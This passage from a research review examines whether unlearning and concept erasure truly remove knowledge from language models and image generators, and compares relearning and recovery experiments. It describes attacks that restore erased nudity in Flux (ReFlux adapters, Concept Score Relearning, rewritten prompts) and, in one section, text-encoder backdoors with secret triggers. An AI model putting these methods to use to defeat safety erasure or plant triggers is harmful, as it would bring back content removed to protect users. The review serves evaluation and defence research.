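In the first version of the invented-birthdays dataset, some names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned facts, as it had with the other datasets. Deeb and Roger found the error after a reviewer's comments and reran the experiment. On the corrected dataset, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Since guessing alone would produce a rate of at least 25%, those two methods seem to have removed nearly all of the information.

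Unlike the other facts, the birthdays had been taught to the model in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Random pairs of names and dates may also be easy to remove because nothing else in the model depends on them, although the model regained the exact years of historical events, which are nearly as isolated. The cause remains uncertain because only one dataset contained fine-tuned facts.

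The wording of the training text also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts about fictional people in different ways and then made them unlearn some of the facts. Unlearning was harder when the models had learned those facts in three phrasings instead of one, or when facts to forget and facts to keep had appeared in the same passage. But using several phrasings for all the facts made unlearning more effective overall.

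Facts in pretraining data usually appear among other facts in long passages, so tests on separate, invented facts may make unlearning look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuned models and measured what the models could still answer after unlearning, without retraining them. Even so, many unlearning benchmarks use invented people, and the birthday result suggests success on these benchmarks may not carry over to knowledge a model learned in pretraining.

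### Relearning after pruning

An earlier experiment tracked how a concept moved to new places in a network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, pruned the top half and retrained the model on the labelling task.

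In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the labelling score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. More of the neurons that responded strongly to place names were now in earlier layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before the pruning. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

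This doesn't show that the concept survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the model could have learned the task again from them. The recovery also wasn't especially fast compared with the original fine-tuning, which took only three passes. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. That model evidently didn't depend most on the neurons that responded most to places.

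The study is better evidence that blocking one set of neurons doesn't stop a network from using others after more training. Much of the concept returned in different neurons, so retraining did not exactly undo the intervention. The intervention also left no usable route in place, since DistilBERT could barely do the task until it was retrained.

### Small networks with readable weights

A more direct approach is to look for the knowledge in the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues) argues that tests of unlearning should do this as well as check a model's answers. The weights of a large model are hard to interpret, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks small enough to interpret.

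Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". It had to output yes if every input in at least one bracket was on. Each bracket, or clause, stands for a concept. Researchers can see the clauses in the first layer, where some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the inputs in one clause. Other neurons suppress false positives.

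Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make the networks unlearn one clause. The first was gradient ascent. In the second, the task vector method, they trained a copy of the network to detect the clause even better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. In the third, distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned the methods so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

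They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data and counted the clause as recovered once the network detected it 80% of the time. The second column of the table gives the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after unlearning, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. The other columns show the median number of passes until recovery.

| Method | Change in weights | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
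|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (46% of runs recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (83% of runs recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had left the clause's weights almost unchanged. This small shift stopped the network from responding, but training on unrelated clauses often reversed it. The distilled network had never seen the target clause, so it is close to the control that experiments on large models lack. Even when trained on the target clause alone, it took about twice as long to recover as the networks that had undergone gradient ascent or task vectors.

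The distance of about 1 for distillation doesn't establish that the new network failed to learn the target clause. A new network will usually assign clauses to different neurons, so its weights would differ even if it had learned that clause. The 80% standard also doesn't count false alarms, so a network that had only become more likely to answer yes would pass. However, the distilled networks didn't recover when retrained on unrelated data, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

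Kodama and colleagues also tested whether unrelated training restores the clause by chance or by moving the weights back along the path they took during unlearning. For each neuron, they compared the direction of the weight change during retraining with the direction during unlearning. On average, 91% to 100% of the length of the retraining change lay along the line of the unlearning change, compared with about 42% for two random directions in a clause with four inputs. The measure is the same whether the weights move back or further away, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved back. Part of the agreement may come from the task itself, because the inputs in a clause play the same role and their weights are likely to rise and fall together.

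They attribute the reversal to features that the clauses partly share, so improving detection of one helps restore another. It is unclear whether the same happens in large models, though Kodama and colleagues cite a study in which image generators regained an erased concept after training on unrelated data.

### Erasing a concept from the embeddings too

If retraining is quick because some of the knowledge remains, removing more of it should make relearning harder. Most unlearning methods for language models change the feedforward blocks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) point out that the embedding matrix, which stores the model's starting vector for each token, also contains knowledge. For example, the vector for "Hogwarts" is already somewhat similar to those for "Harry" and "wand".

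Their method, EMBER, approximates each token's vector as a sum of shared directions, and allows each direction to apply to only a few tokens. It then picks out the directions that mostly belong to tokens from texts about the target concept, and a language model checks the choice. For a token with vector $e$, the edit is

$$e' = e - \delta\sum_{i\in F} y_i z_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of directions tied to the concept, $z_i$ is one of these directions, $y_i$ is how much of it the token's vector contains, and $\delta$ sets the strength. The rest of the vector stays the same, so a model that has unlearned Harry Potter can still talk about Prince Harry. EMBER never changed more than 174 tokens for one concept.

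Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They combined it with RMU and with CRISP, which trains a model to suppress sparse autoencoder features tied to the concept. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked it four-choice questions. The original Llama model had answered 84% correctly, and the original Gemma model 73%.

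| Model and method | After unlearning | After relearning | After unlearning, with EMBER | After relearning, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 23% | 70% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 37% | 76% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemma, RMU | 43% | 56% | 30% | 47% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 33% | 55% | 29% | 42% |

The largest improvement lowered accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%, a relative cut of 33%, or about half when measured from the guessing level of 25%. But these figures don't show how much accuracy the model regained. With RMU on Gemma, relearning added about 13 points without EMBER and 17 with it, so the final score was lower with EMBER only because the model started lower.

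The best result came from combining EMBER with a method that deletes concept directions from the feedforward weights. On Llama, accuracy was 29% after unlearning and 35% after relearning. But accuracy on similar subjects that the model should have kept fell from 92% in the original model to 76%.

A control suggests that the choice of direction matters. Adding random noise of similar size to the same tokens' vectors left the Llama model at 77% before any relearning, compared with 46% for EMBER alone. It is less clear whether the edit removes the knowledge. The edit changes the input vectors for a question about Hogwarts, and later layers may still hold facts that those vectors no longer trigger. Questions that describe the concept without using the edited tokens would help test this. Suslik and colleagues note that editing English tokens would not suppress the concept in other languages.

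Their relearning test also separates old knowledge from new less well than the split-facts test does. Facts about the same novel or war overlap, so retraining on a few paragraphs may help a model answer questions that those paragraphs don't directly cover.

### Restoring erased concepts in image generators

Similar experiments on image generators have mostly restored the concept by training towards it. Flux, a newer family of generators than Stable Diffusion, has no separate cross-attention layers. It joins the text and image vectors and processes them with the same attention operation. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared which words the image attends to in Flux before and after concept erasure. With every erasure method it examined, attention to the tokens that name the concept faded. If a model has erased "soccer", for example, the image no longer draws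 on that word.

The ReFlux attack trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The adapter raises attention to the erased tokens while keeping the rest of the picture stable. It takes up 3.57 megabytes and works for every prompt about its concept. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images from 109 prompts. The middle column is for prompts that a language model rewrote to get around the erasure.

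| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | ReFlux adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, nothing erased | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Erased with EraseAnything | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| Erased with MACE | 30% | 61% | 85% |
| Erased with ConceptPrune | 10% | 40% | 72% |

The adapter also raised the rate from 44% to 100% in the original model (first row), which had no concepts erased, so it amplifies nudity as well as restoring it. With the adapter, the erased models reached rates of 72% to 89%, far above the original model's 44% on the same prompts. These results show that the erased models can still produce such images after a small change, but not how much of the concept remained after erasure.

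The adapter's small size also doesn't show that the concept survived erasure. At 3.57 megabytes, the adapter is tiny compared with the generator, which has about 12 billion parameters. But that is nearly 30 million bits, enough to hold a good deal of information about what something looks like. The attention maps are better evidence that the concept survived, because they show erasure acting on the link between the word and the image. A stronger test would be to repeat the adapter training on a generator that had never seen the concept.

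*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attack on Flux and the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in an image, while Flux predicts the direction in which the image should change. In both models, adding a concept to the prompt shifts the prediction. The attack measures that shift in the original model and trains the erased model to reproduce an exaggerated version of it.

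Averaged over six erasure methods, the share of images showing explicit nudity rose from 7.6% to 50.5% in Flux and from 8.6% to 40.3% in Stable Diffusion. The share showing violence rose from 21.3% to 71.4% in Flux and from 39.0% to 59.9% in Stable Diffusion. Results for artistic styles varied more. In Flux, a classifier's top three predictions included Picasso for 73% of the images meant to be in his style, but included Van Gogh for only 22% of the images meant to be in his. Relationships such as hugging were harder to restore than objects.

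In the same tests, ReFlux raised explicit nudity in Flux only to an average of 11%, far below the 72% or more that Jiang and colleagues report. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of success, and Tae and colleagues count only the more explicit categories of nudity. The gap is still large enough to suggest that results for these attacks depend heavily on the details of the test.

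Concept Score Relearning is even weaker evidence than ReFlux of what erasure leaves behind, because the original model acts as a teacher. Training can pass information about the concept from the teacher to the erased model, so the attack partly resupplies what was erased. One of the study's own checks supports this. The attack normally trains on images of the concept that the original model has generated. When it used unrelated images instead, explicit nudity in one erased version of Flux reached only 2.8%, compared with 38.3% with the usual images.

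A version of the split-facts test would be more informative. Researchers could erase several painters' styles, retrain the model on some of them and check whether the others return. If the others did return, the retraining would have reversed a block shared by the erased styles, since the retraining data would have contained no examples of those that came back.

### What someone without the weights could do

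Retraining shows that an intervention can be undone, and the split-facts test also shows that, for the methods tried, most of the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning. Both require changing the weights, which users of a model hosted on a company's own servers can't do unless the company also sells fine-tuning.

Concept Score Relearning requires access to both the original model and the erased one. An attacker with that access could simply use the original, so the method is more useful for testing erasure than for attacking a model.

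Only experiments with prompts show what users without access to the weights can recover. In the Flux tests, rewritten prompts produced nudity about as often in the model treated with EraseAnything as in the untreated one, so the erasure gave little protection even against these users. An older prompt attack, Ring-A-Bell, hardly worked on the erased models. For language models, Deeb and Roger cite work in which people extracted hazardous knowledge from RMU models through conversation alone, although those models had resisted many automated attacks.

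Results can also differ between kinds of white-box access. In *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, deleting a direction from the activations raised some unlearned models' scores on the removed subject, while random deletions had no significant effect. Models unlearned with gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery in this test. But Deeb and Roger recovered most pretrained facts by retraining after gradient difference, so a developer who tried only deleting directions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

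Unlearning that only hides knowledge could help a developer who keeps the weights private, since it may be enough to make the knowledge sufficiently hard to reach. If the developer publishes the weights, the knowledge needs to be absent. Distilling a new model or filtering the training data is a more promising way to achieve this than editing the old model.

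## Experiments on image generators with several text encoders

Early versions of Stable Diffusion had a single text encoder, but many later image generators have two or more, like the imagined generator with encoders A and B.

### One prompt, three designs

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a CLIP encoder turns the prompt "a Van Gogh painting of a church" into 77 vectors, one for each token, including padding. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that CLIP's training mainly shaped the vector at the end-of-text marker. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, however, read all 77. Each vector can contain information about earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vectors for "painting" and "church" can also carry the Van Gogh style. All the information from the prompt still passes through this one encoder, which makes the encoder a cut between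 the prompt and the image.

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 pass the prompt to two CLIP encoders of different sizes and to T5, a language model trained only on text. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the generator joins their outputs into one sequence of 333 vectors, 77 from the CLIP encoders and 256 from T5. Each T5 vector can draw on words before and after it, so even the vector for a prompt's opening "a" can carry the style. The denoiser, like Flux's, is a transformer that processes text and image vectors together, so information flows in both directions between them.

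Flux has one CLIP encoder and T5, and uses them in different places. T5 supplies the text sequence, while CLIP condenses the whole prompt into a single "pooled" vector. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that Flux combines this vector with the current denoising step and uses the result to adjust the transformer's computation. If $s$ is the sequence and $y$ is the combined vector, the adjustment is

$$\mathrm{Mod}(s,y) = \alpha(y)\cdot s + \beta(y),$$

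where $\alpha$ rescales the values and $\beta$ shifts them. "Van Gogh" can thus reach the picture through the T5 vectors or through a rescaling and shift in every block.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | One CLIP | Two CLIP, T5 | One CLIP, T5 |
| Text sequence | CLIP | CLIP and T5 | T5 only |
| Attention between text and image | Text to image | Both ways | Both ways |
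| Pooled CLIP vector | No | Yes | Yes |

### Why older erasure methods transfer poorly

Most erasure methods were developed for older image generators. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked which generators 22 earlier methods support. They counted a generator as supported if a method's developers had tested the method on it or published code for it. Nineteen methods support the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five support Flux and only one supports Stable Diffusion 3. Some methods might also work on newer generators on which they haven't been tested.

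*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect concept erasure to be difficult in Flux. Popular methods alter the cross-attention layers, which Flux doesn't have. Some methods also compare word vectors to find related concepts, and this works badly with T5. Fan and colleagues found that the three entries in T5's vocabulary closest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so searching for prompts that defeat the erasure and training against them takes a lot of computation.

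They nevertheless adapted older methods to Flux and generated images from 4,703 prompts. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found 605 in the unmodified model's images. It found 506 after a version of ESD, which retrains the denoiser to steer away from the concept, and 173 after UCE, which calculates new attention weights directly. Excluding armpits, bellies and feet, the counts were 228, 199 and 58.

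UCE removed about three quarters of the more explicit detections, but it also made ordinary images match their prompts much less closely, lowering their CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6. Fan and colleagues' own method, EraseAnything++, also left 58 explicit detections but kept the score at 30.4. It trains a small adapter on Flux's text-processing layers and penalises attention to the concept's tokens. They say every attack they tried succeeded least often against EraseAnything++, but their figures show this for only one of the four. ReFlux, the adapter attack on erased models, still succeeded against it 86% of the time.

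Li and colleagues' erasure method, CeFlune, aims not to depend on a particular generator design. It compares how each linear module in a generator responds to a prompt containing the concept and to empty text, then retrains the modules that respond most distinctively. Both older and newer generators contain linear modules, so the method can look for the right ones to retrain in each. In their tests, five attacks had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against the other erasure methods they compared.

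### Which encoder is enough for what

Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, removed one encoder's contribution at a time from FLUX schnell, a fast version of FLUX. They used 1,000 short prompts of about 10 tokens each and 1,000 long ones of about 77. The table gives the CLIP scores.

| Encoders in use | Short prompts | Long prompts |
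|---|---|---|
| CLIP and T5 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| T5 only | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| CLIP only | 28.9 | 30.7 |

On short prompts, either encoder alone kept most of the match between prompt and picture. An OR gate would produce this pattern, but the comparison lacks a score with both encoders removed. On long prompts, the CLIP vector made little difference. T5 may matter more even on short prompts, where a second measure, ImageReward, fell from 6.2 to 4.5 without CLIP and to 1.5 without T5. These scores are for whole prompts, so a particular concept might depend more on one encoder. Starodubcev and colleagues also note that some newer generators leave out the pooled vector, which removes one pathway.

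The encoders also carry different information inside Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained classifiers to detect, from a concept's text vectors, whether the generator was leaving the concept out of the picture. The classifiers worked well on T5 vectors midway through generation but poorly on CLIP vectors throughout. As with other classifier tests, this result doesn't show how much each encoder influences the picture.

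Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, studied backdoors, hidden changes that make a model produce chosen content when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. They altered each of the three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 separately, then tested every combination of altered and normal encoders. When a prompt contained the trigger, the altered encoders learned to produce roughly the vectors that the original encoders would produce for a different, chosen prompt.

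| What the backdoor changed | Smallest set of encoders that worked as well as all three | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |
| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| An action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| The whole scene | All three | 98% |

When only the two CLIP encoders were altered, the backdoor replaced the whole scene 70% of the time, so T5 must have some influence on what the scene contains. Altering only the larger CLIP encoder was enough to replace an object, even though the other two encoders still represented the original one.

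The backdoor results are only indirect evidence about erasure. Suppose a user asks for a dog and the larger CLIP encoder supplies the vectors for a cat. The picture shows a cat because that encoder's signal outweighs the other two. If a developer instead edits the encoder so that "dog" produces the vectors for "animal", a dog may well appear, because those vectors are compatible with a dog and the other encoders still supply the vectors for one. A developer removing content has to deal with every set of encoders strong enough to produce it, whereas inserting content takes only one such set. The results suggest that erasing an object requires editing the larger CLIP encoder, but they don't suggest that editing it would be enough.

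### Editing only CLIP

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested erasure with an edit to CLIP alone. Their method, HiRM, retrains only CLIP's first block, where earlier research had located many visual attributes. The training objective, however, applies to the output of the last block. In the version they moved to Flux, HiRM pushes the final vectors for prompts about the concept towards random directions, much as RMU does in language models. If $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the strength, HiRM minimises

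$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-c\,\hat r_t\rVert^2$$

over the $T$ positions. Lee and colleagues had first tried scrambling the first block's own output. This almost eliminated nudity but badly damaged unrelated images, probably because many concepts share the features in that block.

HiRM was used to edit the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the edited encoder was then put into Flux without further training. The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are collections of adversarial prompts, and Ring-A-Bell is divided by prompt length. I2P contains prompts from real users.

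| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With HiRM | Flux | With HiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | 95.79% | 0.00% | 88.42% | 37.89% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 38 tokens | 95.79% | 2.11% | 87.37% | 38.95% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | 89.47% | 0.00% | 87.37% | 44.21% |
| MMA | 67.90% | 8.00% | 25.40% | 9.70% |
| I2P | 17.80% | 0.96% | 4.49% | 3.23% |

In Flux, HiRM cut nudity by 49% to 57% on Ring-A-Bell, 62% on MMA and 28% on I2P. The score for how well images match ordinary prompts did not change. T5 is the likely remaining route, because the edited encoder, CLIP, influences Flux only through the pooled vector. The reduction on Ring-A-Bell was also slightly smaller for the longest prompts, where Starodubcev and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP matters least.

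The halving may still overstate how much of the concept CLIP normally delivers. HiRM replaces the concept in the pooled vector with something unusual rather than just deleting it, and this replacement affects every block and might disrupt the image in other ways. Setting the pooled vector to zero on the same prompts would show how much of the reduction comes from losing CLIP's information.

Lee and colleagues also combined HiRM with edits to Flux's denoiser. On the 16-token prompts, adding HiRM to ESD reduced the nudity rate from 41.05% to 12.63%, and adding it to the original EraseAnything reduced the rate from 29.47% to 3.16%. HiRM alone had left 43% of the original rate. The same proportional reduction after EraseAnything would have left 12.6%, four times the measured rate. Redundant routes could explain the difference, but the percentages fit a test of only 95 prompts, in which 3.16%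 is three images. With a third denoiser method, however, adding HiRM raised the rate on MMA from 3.20% to 4.40%.

### Aligning every encoder

TEA, the method behind the concept risk bound, retrains all of a generator's text encoders. Farashah and colleagues wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and paired each with five similar prompts that did not. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their vectors, while the encoder learns to make those vectors indistinguishable. A second training term keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values.

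They aligned the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, then moved the smaller CLIP encoder and T5 into Flux, again without further training. P4D is another collection of adversarial prompts.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | With TEA | Flux | With TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 43.30% | 5.40% | 67.90% | 12.20% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 37.97% | 6.33% | 72.15% | 48.10% |
| P4D | 47.11% | 10.74% | 58.68% | 13.22% |
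| Average | 42.79% | 7.49% | 66.24% | 24.51% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the average from 92.58% to 1.14%. Erasure was therefore weaker on the newer generators, even though every encoder was treated. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 32.25 to 31.13.

Some information about the concept may have survived in the aligned encoders. The XOR problem is one possible reason, because Farashah and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each encoder, and each discriminator judged one vector at a time. They didn't test this explanation or whether further training could restore the concept.

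The results for TEA and HiRM can't be compared directly, because the figures differ even before erasure. On MMA, unmodified Flux produced nudity 25.40% of the time in Lee and colleagues' test and 67.90% in Farashah and colleagues' test. Both used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the body parts they counted. On Ring-A-Bell, editing CLIP alone removed about half of the nudity in Flux, while aligning both encoders removed only a third. This surprising difference may come from the tests, since the two groups used different thresholds for Ring-A-Bell and probably different prompts.

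### How much of the remaining nudity is real?

The 48.10% on Ring-A-Bell seemed out of line with the other results, so Farashah and colleagues looked at some of the images. The people in the examples they show are clothed, and NudeNet had flagged bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. The researchers then gave the same images to LlavaGuard, a model that rates whether an image is unsafe and why, and counted only ratings for sexual content or nudity.

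| Test | Flux, NudeNet | With TEA, NudeNet | Flux, LlavaGuard | With TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

Farashah and colleagues think LlavaGuard is more suitable for these images because it doesn't rate an image unsafe just for showing exposed skin on a clothed person. NudeNet probably does overstate how much nudity remains after erasure. But LlavaGuard also gives much lower rates for the unmodified model, and some of the images it rated safe may show real nudity. People would have to label a random sample to establish how often each program is wrong. By both measures, TEA helped on all three collections and Ring-A-Bell remained the hardest, with LlavaGuard still rating 16% of its images unsafe.

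The choice of judge can also change which method looks best. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lee and colleagues found that HiRM and RECE were about equally effective when NudeNet scored the images, but HiRM did better when a multimodal language model scored them.

A low detection rate can be misleading too. Farashah and colleagues erased up to ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an erased person as recognised only if a program identified the face, so an image with no face counted as a successful erasure. ESD produced a detectable face in 66% to 74% of its images of erased celebrities. TEA did so in at least 96.8%, and the program recognised the erased person less than 1% of the time. However, erasing ten people also reduced recognition of other celebrities, from 89.8% in the original model to 82.6%.

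### How attention copies a concept to other words

Even within one encoder, a concept can reach the generator through several text vectors, because attention copies information between positions. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) show this in *CE-SDWV* with a prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where adding the word "naked" also changed the vectors for "smile" and for the end-of-text marker. After they removed "naked" from the text vectors, the generator could still produce sexual content from the information left in the other vectors.

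Farashah and colleagues tested whether this matters for erasure. They marked the words that expressed nudity in every training prompt, then retrained TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, aligning only the vectors at those words and keeping the other training settings the same.

| Positions aligned | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% |
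| The concept's own words | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 11.76% |
| Every position except padding | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that the denoiser can still use information from any position left out of the alignment. Aligning every position reduced quality slightly, lowering the CLIP score from 30.88 to 30.65. The original model scored 31.51.

Copying by attention is a plausible explanation, especially given Tu and colleagues' example, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. All positions share the encoder's weights, so aligning more of them also makes the edit stronger. Farashah and colleagues could test whether this matters by aligning only the concept's words, but more strongly, until the loss of quality matched that of full TEA. If MMA prompts still succeeded much more often than they do against full TEA, strength alone could not explain the difference.

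TEA was tested only on a generator with a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux also use T5, whose bidirectional attention should spread a concept more widely through the prompt, so aligning only the concept's words might work even less well there. The concept could also return through padding. *ASemConsist* (2025) finds that padding vectors can still influence Flux's images, and TEA's training objective leaves them out. Retraining the encoder changes those vectors anyway, but doesn't necessarily remove the concept from them.

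### Concepts that appear later in a video

Erasing a concept from a video generator requires keeping it out of every frame. Fan and colleagues applied EraseAnything++ to Open-Sora, a video generator that also uses T5 and a transformer. Their method first erases the concept from the opening frame, then extends the training to the whole video, including the attention between frames. To see what the second step contributes, they measured how often the concept appeared later in videos whose first 10% of frames were free of it.

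| Test | Opening frame only | Whole video |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, detailed prompts | 23.57% | 7.18% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 10.91% | 3.76% |
| Objects, classifier's first guess | 24.38% | 6.71% |

The share of videos that started clean was similar in both versions (88.2% and 90.6%), so a difference in the starting videos is unlikely to explain the result.

Fan and colleagues attribute the late appearances to information leaking between frames. But if the opening frames don't show the concept, the later ones may get it directly from the prompt. For 32% of the detailed nudity prompts, even the unmodified generator showed no nudity in the first frame, so some late appearances follow the order of events in the prompt. Keeping the opening frames and generating the rest from a harmless prompt could help distinguish the two explanations. If the concept still appeared, the earlier frames would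 be the more likely source.

Erasure can also reduce motion in generated videos. Fan and colleagues report that 57.64% of the original model's videos contained real motion, compared with 55.83% after EraseAnything++ and only 19.44% after an earlier method, VideoEraser. Some of VideoEraser's videos were almost still and never showed the action in the prompt.

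## Experiments that send the same content through different inputs

Developers usually use text both to suppress a behaviour and to test whether it is gone. A stricter test keeps the treated model and the concept the same but presents the concept in another form, such as a picture, a recording or another language. If the behaviour returns, the intervention may have worked for only some kinds of input. That conclusion holds only if the new input carries no more information than the old one, and many of these tests don't meet this condition.

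### Erased concepts and inputs other than words

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday concepts, such as "airplane" and "dog", from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler also trains the generator against adversarial prompts. They then used a detector to check the images for the concept. Before erasure, it found the concept in 96.1% of images from ordinary prompts.

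They also tried two inputs that people use for personalising and editing images. A learned embedding is a vector that software fits to reference pictures of an object so that it works like a new word. An inverted picture is the noise from which a generator could rebuild a finished picture, found by running the generator backwards. In the white-box tests, the researchers made these inputs with the erased generator itself. In the black-box tests, they made them with the original generator and then gave them to the erased one. The table shows how often the concept appeared, using an empty prompt for the inverted pictures.

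| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted picture, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted picture, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's adversarial training protected against adversarial prompts and black-box embeddings, but only partially against white-box embeddings and hardly at all against inverted images.

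These inputs carry very different amounts of information. Picking one of ten concepts takes just over three bits, while a learned embedding for this generator has 768 numbers and an inverted picture has 16,384. In the inversion test with an empty prompt, the generator rebuilds a picture it has just received in another form. A generator never trained on pictures of aeroplanes might also be able to do that, so the rates above 90% could reflect information supplied by the input more than knowledge that survived in the model. Repeating the test with pictures of something absent from the training data would help to distinguish these explanations.

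*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) partly addresses this problem by also measuring how likely the starting noise is. It argues that if a generator has lost a concept, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of it. For many erasure methods, it found likely noise that did. This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, but it still needs a comparison with objects the generator never learned.

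Someone can get around the erasure by editing an existing picture, regardless of what the generator retains. In *ACE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) erased the cartoon character Pikachu with ESD and then asked an editing program to add sunglasses to a picture of Pikachu. The program added them because the request never used the word that triggers the erasure. Consistent with this explanation, Weng and colleagues' white-box rates for inverted pictures were lower when the prompt named the erased concept than when it was empty, though still above 50%.

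Wang and colleagues' remedy uses the way generators follow prompts. At each step, the generator makes one noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one without it, $\epsilon_u$. It combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + \omega(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u).$$

With a typical $\omega$ of 7.5, this equals $7.5\,\epsilon_c - 6.5\,\epsilon_u$. The prediction without the prompt has a negative weight, so training it to move towards Pikachu pushes the final image away from Pikachu, whatever the prompt says. In Wang and colleagues' examples, this blocked edits to pictures of an erased character but still allowed edits to others. But with an empty prompt, the two predictions are the same and the combination is $\epsilon_u$, which training has moved towards the erased concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add a correction during training to limit it.

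Weng and colleagues instead remove the information from the input. Their defence uses attention maps to find the region tied to the concept and replaces that region with fresh noise partway through generation. In the white-box inversion test, the defence lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler.

### Misdirecting the generator or making a concept unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that erasure can work in two ways. It can interfere with guidance, the process by which a prompt steers the image, so that the prompt "church" no longer produces images of churches even though the generator can still draw them. It can also make the generator less likely to draw churches under any circumstances.

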